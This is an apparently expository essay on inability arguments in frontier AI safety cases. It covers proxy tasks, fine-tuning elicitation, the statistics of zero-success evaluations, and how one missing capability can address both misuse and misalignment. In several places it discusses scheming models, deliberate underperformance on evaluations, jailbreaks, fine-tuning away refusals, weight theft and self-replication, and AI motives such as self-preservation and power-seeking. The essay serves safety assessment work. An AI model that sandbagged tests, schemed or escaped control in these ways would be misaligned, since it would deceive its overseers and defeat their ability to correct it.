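# Inability Arguments in AI Safety Cases and Their Shared Role Against Misuse and Misalignment

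## Safety cases and the claim that a model cannot cause the harm

In an inability argument, a developer claims that an AI model could not cause a given catastrophe even if all its safeguards were removed and someone, or the model itself, tried to cause it. For example, a model that cannot find serious flaws in software is of no use to a criminal who wants to break into a power company's network. For the same reason, the model is no danger as a hacker in its own right, even if it had acquired aims that its developer never intended.

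An inability argument is normally part of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting ("frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day). The developer bears the burden of proof, and a reviewer starts by assuming the system is unsafe. A list of tests passed or standards followed is not enough without an explanation of why passing or following them keeps people from harm.

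### From reactors to language models

Safety cases developed in British industry, largely in response to accidents. In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale caught fire, which led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*). Under a later act, of 1965, every nuclear plant needs a licence to operate, and one of the standard licence conditions is an adequate safety case. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces the idea's spread to the chemical industry. An explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, the Seveso disaster in Italy two years later prompted a European directive, and from 1984 British rules required manufacturers to set out in writing what could go wrong at their sites and what they were doing about it. After 167 men died on the Piper Alpha oil platform in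 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry endorsed safety cases for the offshore industry. Regulations of 1992 put some of the inquiry's main recommendations into effect, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995).

Under all these rules, the plant's operator writes the safety case, because whoever creates a risk has to manage it and knows most about it. An independent regulator then challenges the case and can forbid the activity. Wilkinson, an offshore safety official, thought that the process of writing a case did more good than the finished document. On one platform from the 1970s, the people preparing the case noticed long stretches of pressure-relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves, and the operator spent about £6 million fixing this.

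*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of six British industries that used safety cases by 2024. Fields that have adopted them include defence, aerospace and self-driving cars. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

At least one safety case has failed badly. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all fourteen people on board. Its safety case had declared it safe. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry, recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the manufacturers took four years to produce the safety case and that the engineers at the aircraft's home base had no part in it. Officials approved it at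 a slide presentation, although nobody had properly dealt with 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one. Haddon-Cave called this "paper safety". He still considers safety cases invaluable, but he wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for dangers. Clymer and colleagues adapted the proposal for AI, suggesting that outside experts write a risk case against the model and that regulators read it alongside the developer's safety case. This precaution suits inability arguments especially well, because the developer has to show that the model lacks a capability, and tests will not reveal a danger that nobody thought to list.

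### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers commonly divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence as something that establishes a fact, such as a test result, and an argument as the reasoning that connects the two. For the model in the hacking example, the claim might be that it cannot break into a well-defended network, and the evidence might be its scores on practice break-ins. The argument would then have to give a reason to think that a model that fails on the practice networks would also fail on a real one.

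That middle part can fail in many ways. For example, the scores may be accurate but the practice networks may be a poor imitation of real ones. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a specific reason why a claim may not hold despite the evidence for it. A full safety case splits the main claim into progressively smaller claims until each rests on some piece of evidence. Engineers often draw this structure as a tree. Haddon-Cave had seen such drawings run to several yards, and warned against taking comfort from their complexity.

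### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments an AI developer can make into four kinds, and explain them with the example of a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of a reliable security firm vouches for its safety (deference).

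A developer who makes an inability argument about biological weapons claims that its chatbot knows too little biology to get anyone to a weapon, in any setting where the chatbot could realistically end up. This claim is demanding because it has to hold even for a model that anyone may download and alter. The argument therefore has to account for hostile use of the model's weights, fine-tuning and scaffolding. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training has adjusted and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer's permission. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights and so its behaviour. Scaffolding is additional software around a model that, for instance, gives it tools or leads it through a long task step by step.

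If the chatbot does know enough to help, its developer can still argue that it is under control because a second program reads every conversation and blocks the dangerous ones, so no user gets the instructions. The testing resembles the testing for inability, since the developer again has to show that users can't cause the harm, this time with the safeguards running. But the argument holds only if the model's weights are secure, because someone who steals them can run the model without the monitoring program.

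In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the chatbot could help the terrorist but claims that it reliably will not, however the terrorist words the request. Clymer and colleagues include resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training, in this category. In a deference argument, the developer relies on another AI system's judgement that the chatbot is safe. The developer would first have to show that this other system is at least as competent as human experts and reports honestly.

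Clymer and colleagues expected developers to use these kinds of argument in this order as models grow stronger. They rated dangerous capability evaluations, the tests that support an inability argument, as practical and potentially strong evidence. But they thought these evaluations were unlikely to support such an argument for very capable systems, because a model that could automate half of all mental work, measured by economic value, would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities.

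For the early stage, Buhl and colleagues sketched what an inability safety case might look like. They imagined a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), open to anyone with a free online account. Its developer has to show that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths is below one in ten million. The developer argues that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried, because it crosses none of a set of capability red lines. The evidence consists of expert opinion on where the lines should be, test results, a report from outside testers and a forecast of how much later improvements could add to the model's capabilities. The case allows for a year of expected progress in scaffolding and prompting, and for further training with over a tenth of the computation used in the original training. Beyond that, the developer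 must write a new case.

The sketch was an illustration, and its creators did not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-future models. Its weak point is the step from evidence to objective, because expert opinion and test scores do not establish a probability of one in ten million. Buhl and colleagues themselves suggest that early safety cases might aim at something more measurable, such as staying below a capability threshold. There is also no agreement on what probability of harm is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues mention, also as an example, a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe over the deployment period, which is ten thousand times higher if that period is a year.

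### Who intends the harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), groups dangers by which party, if any, has bad intent. It does so because defending against hostile people is very different from defending against a hostile AI system. In misuse, a user deliberately has the system do harm against the developer's wishes, for example by getting its help with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving confident answers that it knows are wrong but that stand up to human checking.

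Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" more broadly than people do in ordinary speech. For them, a system knowingly causes harm if the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training, even if the system could not put that reason into words. Harm from a learned bias therefore counts. If a system jokes about death with no way of telling that the user is at a funeral, they class the harm as a mistake. Their plan does not address mistakes, or harms that arise from interactions among many people and systems when no single one is at fault. Misuse and misalignment can also occur together, as when a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights.

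An inability argument hardly depends on intent, though intent matters a great deal for the choice of safeguards. Shah and colleagues describe two sorts of safety case against misuse: the system lacks the capability to cause harm, or its safeguards have held up well enough when testers attacked them. Their list for misalignment also starts with inability, meaning that the system could not cause severe harm even if it were trying to. The other cases on that list are based on supervision of the system's outputs, the incentives in its training, and an understanding of its inner workings. Inability is the only argument on both lists, and Shah and colleagues already warned in April 2025 that it might soon stop applying to misalignment.

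### "Cannot" and "will not"

Most commercial chatbots will decline a request for help with a weapon, even though they may well have the knowledge to provide it. Developers train these models to refuse, but Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that refusal had proved easy to get round with jailbreaks. Shah and colleagues point out that someone who has the weights can often strip out safeguards just by fine-tuning the model. If the model never had the knowledge, an attacker who removes the refusals still can't get it from the model.

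In an inability argument, "cannot" has to mean "cannot without more effort than an attacker could plausibly make", because enough further training could teach a model a great deal that it does not know. Buhl and colleagues try to put a figure on that effort by including an allowance for extra training in their sketch. An attacker may be able to remove a refusal with one well-made prompt, but supplying missing expertise is harder because the attacker first has to find material that contains it.

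Even specialists conflate a model's inability to cause harm with its refusal to do so. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies to build a catalogue of the claims, arguments and evidence used in safety cases. Their category of "capability-limited" claims includes both inability and refusal. Their example of what they call an intrinsic argument begins with the claim that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used", then cites, apparently as support, training that enforces refusal across the tested scenarios. But the claim covers every later modification, and refusals in those scenarios are evidence only about the model as it was when tested.

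Lee and colleagues group ignorance with refusal because both are limits inside the model, as distinct from limits that outside software imposes. They also say that their categories overlap. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether a limit would hold up against an attacker, and on that test refusal belongs with trustworthiness.

Under Google DeepMind's approach, as Shah and colleagues describe it, a model found to lack the dangerous capability needs no safeguards against misuse. A developer who mistook refusal for inability might therefore leave the weights lightly guarded, and a thief could then fine-tune the refusals away. Refusal is also poor evidence about misalignment, because refusal training teaches a model to turn down users' requests, and a model pursuing its own aim is not responding to a request.

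## How an inability argument is built, from threat to test score

Developers can't directly test for the harms that worry them most, such as a chatbot helping a terrorist build a bioweapon. To show that a model lacks such an ability, a developer has to test it on safer tasks and then argue that a model that fails them would also fail at the harmful one. Clymer and colleagues break this argument into five claims, and the argument fails if any one of them is wrong.

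### From pathways to proxy tasks

A red team, a group of people who play the attacker, first lists the strategies by which a user, or the model itself, could cause the catastrophe if nothing restrained the model. For each strategy, the team chooses a proxy task, a safe task that any model able to carry out the strategy should be able to do. In one of Clymer and colleagues' examples, a model breaks into its developer's servers to steal the weights of a stronger model, and the proxy task is to spot weaknesses in a login system from a list of relevant information. In another, a model supports itself online and copies itself until it has a lot of money, and the proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

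The developer then claims that a model that fails the proxy could not carry out the strategy. This works best when the proxy is easy. For example, a model that cannot open the account is very unlikely to run a business through it. But if the proxy is harder than the real step, failure shows very little, because the model might still manage the real step.

The model also has to fail the proxy tasks after the red team has tried to teach it to do them. Red teamers do the tasks themselves, record how they did them, and fine-tune the model on the recordings. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues called this supervised fine-tuning the gold standard for inability arguments. They considered failure after reinforcement learning weaker evidence of inability. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. This does not directly push the model to explore intelligently,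 and if it never happens to succeed, it has nothing to learn from.

The argument therefore also has to claim that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it. This may be false if the recordings are too few, too alike, or show the wrong method. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that could solve hard physics problems either by deriving an exact answer or by writing a simulation. If the model is much better at simulation and all the recordings show derivations, fine-tuning will steer it towards its weaker method and its score will be too low. A model might even resist the training on purpose, which needs separate treatment. Clymer and colleagues thought that researchers did not yet understand well when fine-tuning is reliable.

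The developer must also claim that the inability will last as long as the model is in use, which depends on how much people can improve the model after its release.

The remaining claim is that the red team was "sufficiently competitive" with real adversaries at finding strategies, since it will certainly miss some. To support this, the developer has to work out who those adversaries are, what resources they have and how badly they want to cause a catastrophe. The red team also probably won't find the best scaffolding for any given task. And a model might think of a strategy that no human did, which developers could try to rule out by testing how well it plans. Of the five claims, this one looks hardest to support with a score, because the model's results cover only the tasks that were chosen.

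### How capabilities depend on one another

Most attacks require several capabilities. Balesni and colleagues suggest drawing these as a graph, with a point for each capability and arrows showing which capabilities depend on or feed into others (the arrows never form a loop). Evaluators then design tasks that cover every point, run them, turn each result into a probability that the model can do the task, and combine these into a probability for the dangerous capability at the top. Balesni and colleagues observe that evaluators usually don't draw the graph or assign explicit probabilities.

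Combining the results is difficult because the abilities tested may be related and the list of threats may be incomplete. Suppose a break-in requires finding a flaw in some software, writing code that exploits it, and staying unnoticed, and the tests give probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 per cent that the model can do each of these. Multiplying them gives 2 per cent, but this assumes that the abilities are unrelated, and a model that can write a working exploit is probably better than most at finding flaws too. If a model with the rarest ability always had the other two, the answer would be 10 per cent. A second route into the network, such as tricking an employee out of a password, would raise the total further. If the evaluators never thought of that route, it would be missing from the graph, and more testing of the steps already there would not add it. Balesni and colleagues say there is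 no agreed procedure for making sure that a list of threats is complete.

If every route to the harm in a graph passes through one capability, the developer only needs to show that the model lacks that capability. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct inability arguments, in which evaluators test the dangerous action, from indirect ones, in which they test for a skill that the action is assumed to need. Realistic direct tests of manipulation require human participants. In an indirect argument, the developer could instead show that the model is poor at planning, at understanding its own situation, or at working out what people believe and want. This argument needs the extra premise that manipulation requires these skills.

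Such premises can be wrong. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. One premise was that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, looked for counterexamples and found the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update from a security company crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The failure required no stealth, because the update went out through a privileged channel and the ordinary checks did not stop it.

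The reviewers also separated three questions that a single test score tends to blur together: whether the tasks are a reasonable stand-in for the capability, whether the model really did badly on them, and whether doing badly means it lacks the capability in actual use. They judged that DeepMind's results gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use, which is the claim for which an inability argument most needs evidence.

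### A worked case: an amateur attacks the power grid

The most detailed public plan for an inability argument is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute. It sets out how a developer could argue that a hypothetical model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. The researchers meant it as a proof of concept and warned that some of its claims could turn out to be false.

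The argument starts from risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert" looks for flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply, and exploits them. This person might be a data analyst or an engineer, with some technical skill but little or no knowledge of security, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to work. The next attacker up is a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. At the top is a well-resourced state that can spend up to a billion dollars on one operation. An AI model gives uplift if it lets an attacker perform like someone from a higher tier, so the developer has to show that the model cannot help a technical non-expert perform like an apprentice.

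Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the risk models that require the least sophisticated capabilities, reasoning that an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This is sensible where harder attacks require everything the easy ones do and more. The inference is less safe when the model is assisting people, because an expert can pick out the one good suggestion in ten that an amateur would often miss, so a model that can't help amateurs with easy attacks may still help experts with harder ones. To support its choice of risk models, the developer can cite work by outside authorities or have outsiders check its own. The main defeater is that governments may know of attack methods they don't disclose, so Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity agencies.

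The chosen risk model has two sets of proxy tasks, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. Both consist of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to retrieve a string of characters hidden in a computer system. In the first set, the model might have to say which file contains a flaw and then point to the faulty code. The developer can defend the choice of tasks by showing that they resemble the steps of a real attack, or that people who do well on them are also good at real attacks. One defeater is that evaluators under commercial pressure have a reason to pick tasks that the model does badly on. Another is that abilities may interact, so scores on separate tasks may not reflect what the model could do by combining those abilities.

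The evaluators then set the threshold, ideally by giving the same tasks to real non-experts and real apprentices, who can use only an internet search. Say the non-experts solve 10 per cent of the challenges and the apprentices 35 per cent (these figures are illustrative). A non-expert who solves 20 per cent with the model's help has doubled the score but is still below the apprentices, and so has received no uplift by the template's definition. The result depends heavily on how far apart the tiers are. It also doesn't reflect the number of attacks, so a model that left every attacker at the same level of skill but let each of them attack ten times as often would pass. Goemans and colleagues list this among the problems they leave open. They add that volunteers in a study may lack the motivation of real attackers and face different practical limits, and that an inability case is less credible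 without reliable data on uplift.

One way to run the tests is an expensive human uplift study, in which people do the tasks with the model's help through a chat window. Another is an automated test, in which the model works as an agent, on its own or with hints from an evaluator. Goemans and colleagues want automated tests as well as human studies because an attacker with some technical skill could build such an agent, and it might do better than the attacker would by chatting with the model.

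In the template, the effort evaluators must put into bringing out the model's ability depends on the attacker, and an amateur may require less than a state. At the most demanding level, evaluators keep refining prompts, tools and fine-tuning until they see no more accidental failures and further work gains them little. They document this process and have independent reviewers read the transcripts. Even so, a state may have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on, and attackers have reasons to keep their best techniques secret. The template addresses both problems by setting the threshold conservatively, so that a model that performed somewhat better in the real world than in the test would still not be dangerous. Goemans and colleagues treat deliberate underperformance by the model as a separate way for the test to go wrong, one that was still hypothetical in 2024.

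The finished case contains no probability of harm. Goemans and colleagues stated the threshold in words because they thought a number would suggest more precision than anyone could yet deliver. That is more candid than the one-in-ten-million figure in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. But it leaves each claim in the case either true or false, so the developer cannot record being, for instance, fairly sure of the proxy tasks and much less sure of the human baseline. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness too.

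### What a run of failures proves

A model that fails every test may still have the capability being tested, as some simple arithmetic shows. The figures below are hypothetical.

Suppose a model fails at all 50 of its independent attempts at a break-in. Its true success rate, p, might be zero, or just low enough that 50 straight failures are unsurprising. The chance of 50 straight failures is (1 − p)^50, which stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 6 per cent. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the success rate is therefore about 6 per cent. As a rule of thumb, this limit is 3/n after n failures and no successes.

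At a success rate of 6 per cent, the chance that an attacker fails on all of 100 tries is 0.94^100, or about 0.2 per cent, so the attacker has about a 99.8 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The test record with no successes is therefore not enough on its own to distinguish a harmless model from one that is almost certain to get a patient attacker in.

More trials lower the upper limit on the attacker's success rate, but slowly. To be 95 per cent confident that an attacker with 100 tries has less than a 1 per cent chance of success, the developer would have to bring the limit for each try down to about one in 10,000, which takes some 30,000 trials without a success. That is feasible for a multiple-choice quiz but hardly practical for a simulated attack that runs for hours.

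Both parts of this calculation assume that attempts are independent. If a model fails because it lacks one crucial piece of knowledge, its hundredth attempt on the same target will fail just like its first, and the 99.8 per cent figure no longer applies. Similarly, 50 attempts at one challenge provide a lot of evidence about that challenge but little about others. Developers' published results differ in whether they count attempts or challenges. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero or near-zero results reported by several companies. The OpenAI result was for repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's counted whole challenges, with 30 attempts allowed at each. A Google report on Gemini counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once, but allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the challenge's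 complexity. None of these counts can simply be used as n in the 3/n rule. If a company reports "0%" without saying how many attempts it made or how it rounded, nobody can work out an upper limit.

When a task has several steps, an agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) rarely completes them all, so evaluators often start it from a prepared position at each step, as if it had already completed the earlier ones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what a record of nothing but failures proves in such tests. Suppose a task has four steps and the agent fails ten attempts at each. At the paper's 97.5 per cent confidence level, its success rate could still be nearly 9 per cent at all four steps. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it has to succeed four times in a row, and the record is enough to show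 that its chance of completing the task stays below 1 per cent for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record is enough to show this for only 10 attempts.

Real intrusions are often closer to the second situation, since a hacker who has obtained a password usually still has it after failing at the next step. Both figures also rest on the assumption that an agent does no better in a real attack than from the prepared positions. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests do not verify this. An agent that has reached the third step without help may know things about the network that an agent placed there does not.

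Improving tests can achieve more than adding more of them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures a failed attempt by how much it should shift one's belief. If a red-teaming campaign would succeed 90 per cent of the time against a dangerous model and 10 per cent of the time against an acceptably safe one, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of their previous value. If prompts from a fixed list would draw a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries from the dangerous model and once in 2,000 from the safe one, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer to cut the odds as much. So a developer with a limited budget gains more from skilled attackers than from a longer list of prompts. Kaur chose the figures for illustration, and a real developer would need grounds for thinking that the red team would nearly always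 succeed against a dangerous model, such as a record of success against models already known to have the ability.

Kaur also notes that successes and failures are not equally strong evidence, however large the sample. One reproducible success shows that a model has an ability. But repeated failures with one method are very weak evidence that no method could bring the ability out, because a capable model that needs a different method would have failed just as often.

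### Measuring how far away the danger is

A score of zero also doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding. This matters because an inability argument depends on a margin of safety, the distance between what the model can do now and what the harm would require. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring this margin by testing the model on parts of the dangerous task and on easier versions of the whole task.

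Goemans and colleagues' tasks on finding flaws already form a ladder of this kind. On the lowest rung, the model has to find a known flaw from a short description. Higher rungs use flaws that existing scanning software would catch, and the top rung uses complex flaws that nobody has found before. Two models might both score zero on a full attack, while one manages a third of the tasks on the lowest rung and nothing above it, and the other does nearly all the tasks on the lower rungs and 12 out of 50 at the top. Only the first has a comfortable margin. Tasks easier than a full attack also make the statistics more reliable. For example, 12 successes in 50 independent trials place the true rate between about 14 and 37 per cent, and the developer can track that rate from one model to the next, which isn't possible while every score is zero.

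Evaluators can also measure the margin by how much help the model needs. In one test format that Goemans and colleagues describe, a person watches the model work and gives hints or corrections, and the evaluators look for the least help that lets it succeed. The model is far from being able to attack alone if it needs an expert's guidance at every step, but close if it needs only one hint, which an attacker might supply by luck.

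The way evaluators score a task can hide the margin. Capture-the-flag challenges are popular partly because they are easy to mark, since the player either has the flag or doesn't. But all-or-nothing marking conceals partial progress, and Balesni and colleagues cite research suggesting that some apparently sudden jumps in ability come from measures that mask gradual improvement. They think some of the jumps are real, though. In those cases, a wide margin on one model would be a poor guide to the margin on the next.

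There is also no unit for measuring how far a model is from being able to cause a catastrophe. An evaluator can say that a model has reached the third of five levels, but the gap between the top level and a live attack on a defended network may be larger or smaller than the gaps between the levels. Clymer and colleagues' example of a large margin is GPT-2, a model from 2019 that no one would expect to cause a catastrophe. Even in that case, they found it difficult to rule out that later additions, such as better scaffolding, could make a model dangerous, so they want the margin to be large.

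### The objection from safety engineers

In March 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan, three researchers at York who work on safety assurance and law, published *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a broad critique of how AI developers and their advisers write safety cases. They include the work of Clymer, Goemans, Balesni and their colleagues in this critique. They grant that the test methods are rigorous but object that the rest of the safety case is missing.

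Feakins and colleagues write that in older industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and update it until the system is scrapped. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions made throughout its development, and firing dead birds into it to test whether it survives a bird strike is one check among many. Most AI safety cases start from a finished model and argue that it is safe because the developer could find nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues consider that this would be unacceptable in any other safety-critical industry. Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues recommend safety cases partly because other industries rely on them, but that reason loses its force if AI developers leave out most of what those industries do.

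They also find the analysis of hazards thin. Many of the AI papers cover only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. But a flaw in a model's goals could cause smaller harms long before that, and it is unclear when the flaw becomes a hazard or who decides. Outside AI, a named risk owner has to record what has been done about each hazard and answer for whatever risk remains.

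Feakins and colleagues criticise one part of Goemans and colleagues' template. The template divides cyberattacks into familiar kinds, which developers can list and test for, and novel kinds, which they can't. To support the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, it offers three pieces of evidence: monitoring for new threats, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Feakins and colleagues object that the template gives no argument connecting this evidence to the claim.

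The missing argument matters because it would have to show that the developer can spot a novel attack and shut the model down before the damage is done. Goemans and colleagues themselves list two reasons to doubt this: the harm could come too fast, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its own product. A more basic problem is that monitoring and emergency shutdown are safeguards, while an inability argument is supposed to hold without any. For unforeseen attacks, the template therefore implicitly replaces the claim that the model cannot do harm with the claim that the developer can stop it.

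The critique is less convincing where it treats a partial document as if it were meant to be complete. Goemans and colleagues present their template as one component of a full safety case, say that decisions before deployment also need assurance, and leave overall risk outside its scope. The monitoring, the revision procedure and the emergency plan all apply after release. Balesni and colleagues state that their arguments should apply throughout a system's life, because a scheming model could do damage inside the company before any customer sees it. Some of this literature alludes to these stages, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge, but it mostly lacks detail about them.

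They also object to Clymer and colleagues' proposal to add a risk case to the safety case, noting that British defence authorities considered and rejected risk cases, which were meant to replace safety cases anyway. Yet the external review of DeepMind's safety case suggests that the idea has some value. Barrett and colleagues wrote three counter-cases against DeepMind's argument, which drew attention to how narrow some of the tests were and how little the company had said about human oversight. In the third, they agree with Feakins and colleagues that test results cannot justify releasing a system capable of severe harm unless the developer also gives evidence about its processes and organisation.

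The record of a model's development can add to the evidence that it lacks a capability. A model that cannot find flaws in software cannot do so whether its developer was careful or careless, but a reviewer has only evidence that it cannot. Balesni and colleagues mention that nobody needs to test whether GPT-2 can process audio, because its design and training data already show that it can't. Feakins and colleagues mention filtering material about weapons out of the training data. If a developer could show that a model had never seen such material, a run of failed tests would be easier to believe, because there would be a reason for the failures. Without such a reason, a developer with 50 failures and no successes can rely only on the 6 per cent limit.

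## Why one missing capability answers both a malicious user and a misaligned model

A developer who shows that a model cannot hack can argue both that criminals cannot use it for hacking and that it could not hack on its own if it were misaligned. The developer can do this without knowing what users intend or what aims the model picked up in training. But if the evidence comes from tests of people using the model, the conclusion about misalignment needs an extra premise.

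### Intent, capability and opportunity

Security specialists routinely describe a threat by what an attacker wants and can do. The US Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Threat Profile Development Guide* (2026), meant mainly for energy companies, defines a threat profile as a description of the "likely intent, capability, and targets" of the threats to an organisation. AI researchers reason similarly. According to *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking by AI models, loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct a system or shut it down, requires both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) adds opportunity as a third condition, stating that harm arises when a harmful motive and the capability to act on it are combined with absent or ineffective control.

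Deliberate harm needs intent, capability and opportunity, and removing any one of them is enough to prevent it. Trustworthiness arguments concern intent, control arguments concern opportunity, and inability arguments concern capability. If the model can't carry out an attack or help with one, the developer doesn't need to know the motive behind it. This is useful because motives are varied and hard to observe. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* distinguishes five that a model might have: curiosity that takes it beyond its authorised scope, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouritism towards AI, and a desire for approval that conflicts with telling the truth. A human attacker might want money, revenge or a political goal.

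Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed an early version of this reasoning in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They argued that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, *assuming* misuse, misalignment or both. Their examples of extreme harm are tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To release such a model, the developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended. A sound inability argument makes both of these separate, expensive programmes of work unnecessary.

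Intent still matters when a red team decides which harms to test for. A criminal has little reason to sabotage an AI company's safety research, but a misaligned model might have one, so a list based only on what criminals want would miss this harm. Whether the model can cause a listed harm, however, doesn't depend on who wants it.

### Two chains of probabilities

Balesni and colleagues write the probability that a model causes an unacceptable outcome by scheming, at any time from training onwards, as a product of three factors (the vertical bar means "given that"):

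P(harm by scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(causes harm | will scheme)

The formula is a way to organise the reasoning. Developers aren't expected to fill in the numbers, because current methods would very likely produce badly calibrated ones.

No factor can be larger than 1, so the product can't be larger than its smallest factor. If a developer could show that a scheming model would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the harm (an invented figure), the developer could set both of the other factors to 1, without knowing anything about the model's aims, and still conclude that the total risk is below 1 in 1,000. Balesni and colleagues recommend something close to this. They think a safety case can't currently rest mainly on the claim that a model will not scheme, because researchers don't agree on how to make a strong argument for that claim, or on whether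 anyone can. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) endorses their conservative assumption that the model is misaligned.

An inability argument can apply to the first or last step in the chain from scheming to harm. A "scheming inability" argument supports a low P(can scheme) because the model can't work out that hiding its aims would serve them, or can't act on that insight. A "harm inability" argument supports a low P(causes harm | will scheme) because the model lacks the skills to do serious damage even if it schemes.

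Only harm inability also protects against a malicious user. A model that is very bad at scheming might still write excellent attack software for such a user, because the user does the scheming. Even for misalignment, an argument from scheming inability has a weakness, because it relies on the assumption that every route to the harm requires scheming. The CrowdStrike failure, for example, required no stealth.

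P(causes harm | will scheme) is the probability that a model causes harm given that it will scheme, and learning that a model schemes would change most people's estimate of its abilities. Scheming takes some sophistication, so the model would probably be more capable than it had seemed. Its low test scores would also be harder to trust, because it might have underperformed on purpose. A developer who estimates harm from tests that assume an honest model is therefore estimating a different probability.

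Balesni and colleagues exclude misuse from their analysis, but a similar formula for misuse is easy to write:

P(harm by misuse) = P(someone tries) × P(gets the model's help | tries) × P(causes harm | has the model's help)

Vetting customers makes it less likely that a malicious person gets to try misusing the model, and refusals, monitoring and good security make it less likely that they get its help. If anyone can use the model, a cautious developer would set P(someone tries) to 1. If there is also a real chance of jailbreaks or stolen weights, the developer would set P(gets the model's help | tries) to 1 as well. The risk then depends on what an attacker could do with the model's help, and inability makes that factor small.

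The factor won't fall to zero even if the model is useless, because some people can cause the harm without it. Clymer and colleagues account for this by saying that an AI system causes a catastrophe only if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement. The developer is therefore responsible for the risk that the model adds.

The number of attackers also matters, since many small chances of success add up. A misaligned model gets many chances too, because a developer may run many copies of it at once. The copies have the same weights, so they probably share the same aims.

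The misuse formula ends with what a person could do with the model, while the scheming formula ends with what the model could do by itself. To use one set of tests for both, a developer needs a reason to think the model alone is no more dangerous than a person using it.

### The transfer claim and its hidden premise

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues write that many arguments for a model's inability to cause harm through misuse carry over directly to misalignment. For example, they say that if a model is too weak at hacking to cause harm in the hands of a skilled person, it probably can't cause harm by hacking on its own either, even if it is misaligned.

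The claim that a misuse argument also covers misalignment is plausible, but it was made without an explanation. We can reconstruct one with two sets. Let U be everything that a skilled person could bring about with the unrestricted model, and let A be everything that the model could bring about alone. A successful misuse argument shows that U contains no catastrophe. If A lies entirely within U, then A contains no catastrophe either, and the developer needs no separate argument for the misaligned model. If part of A lies outside U, that part may contain a catastrophe that the misuse argument doesn't rule out.

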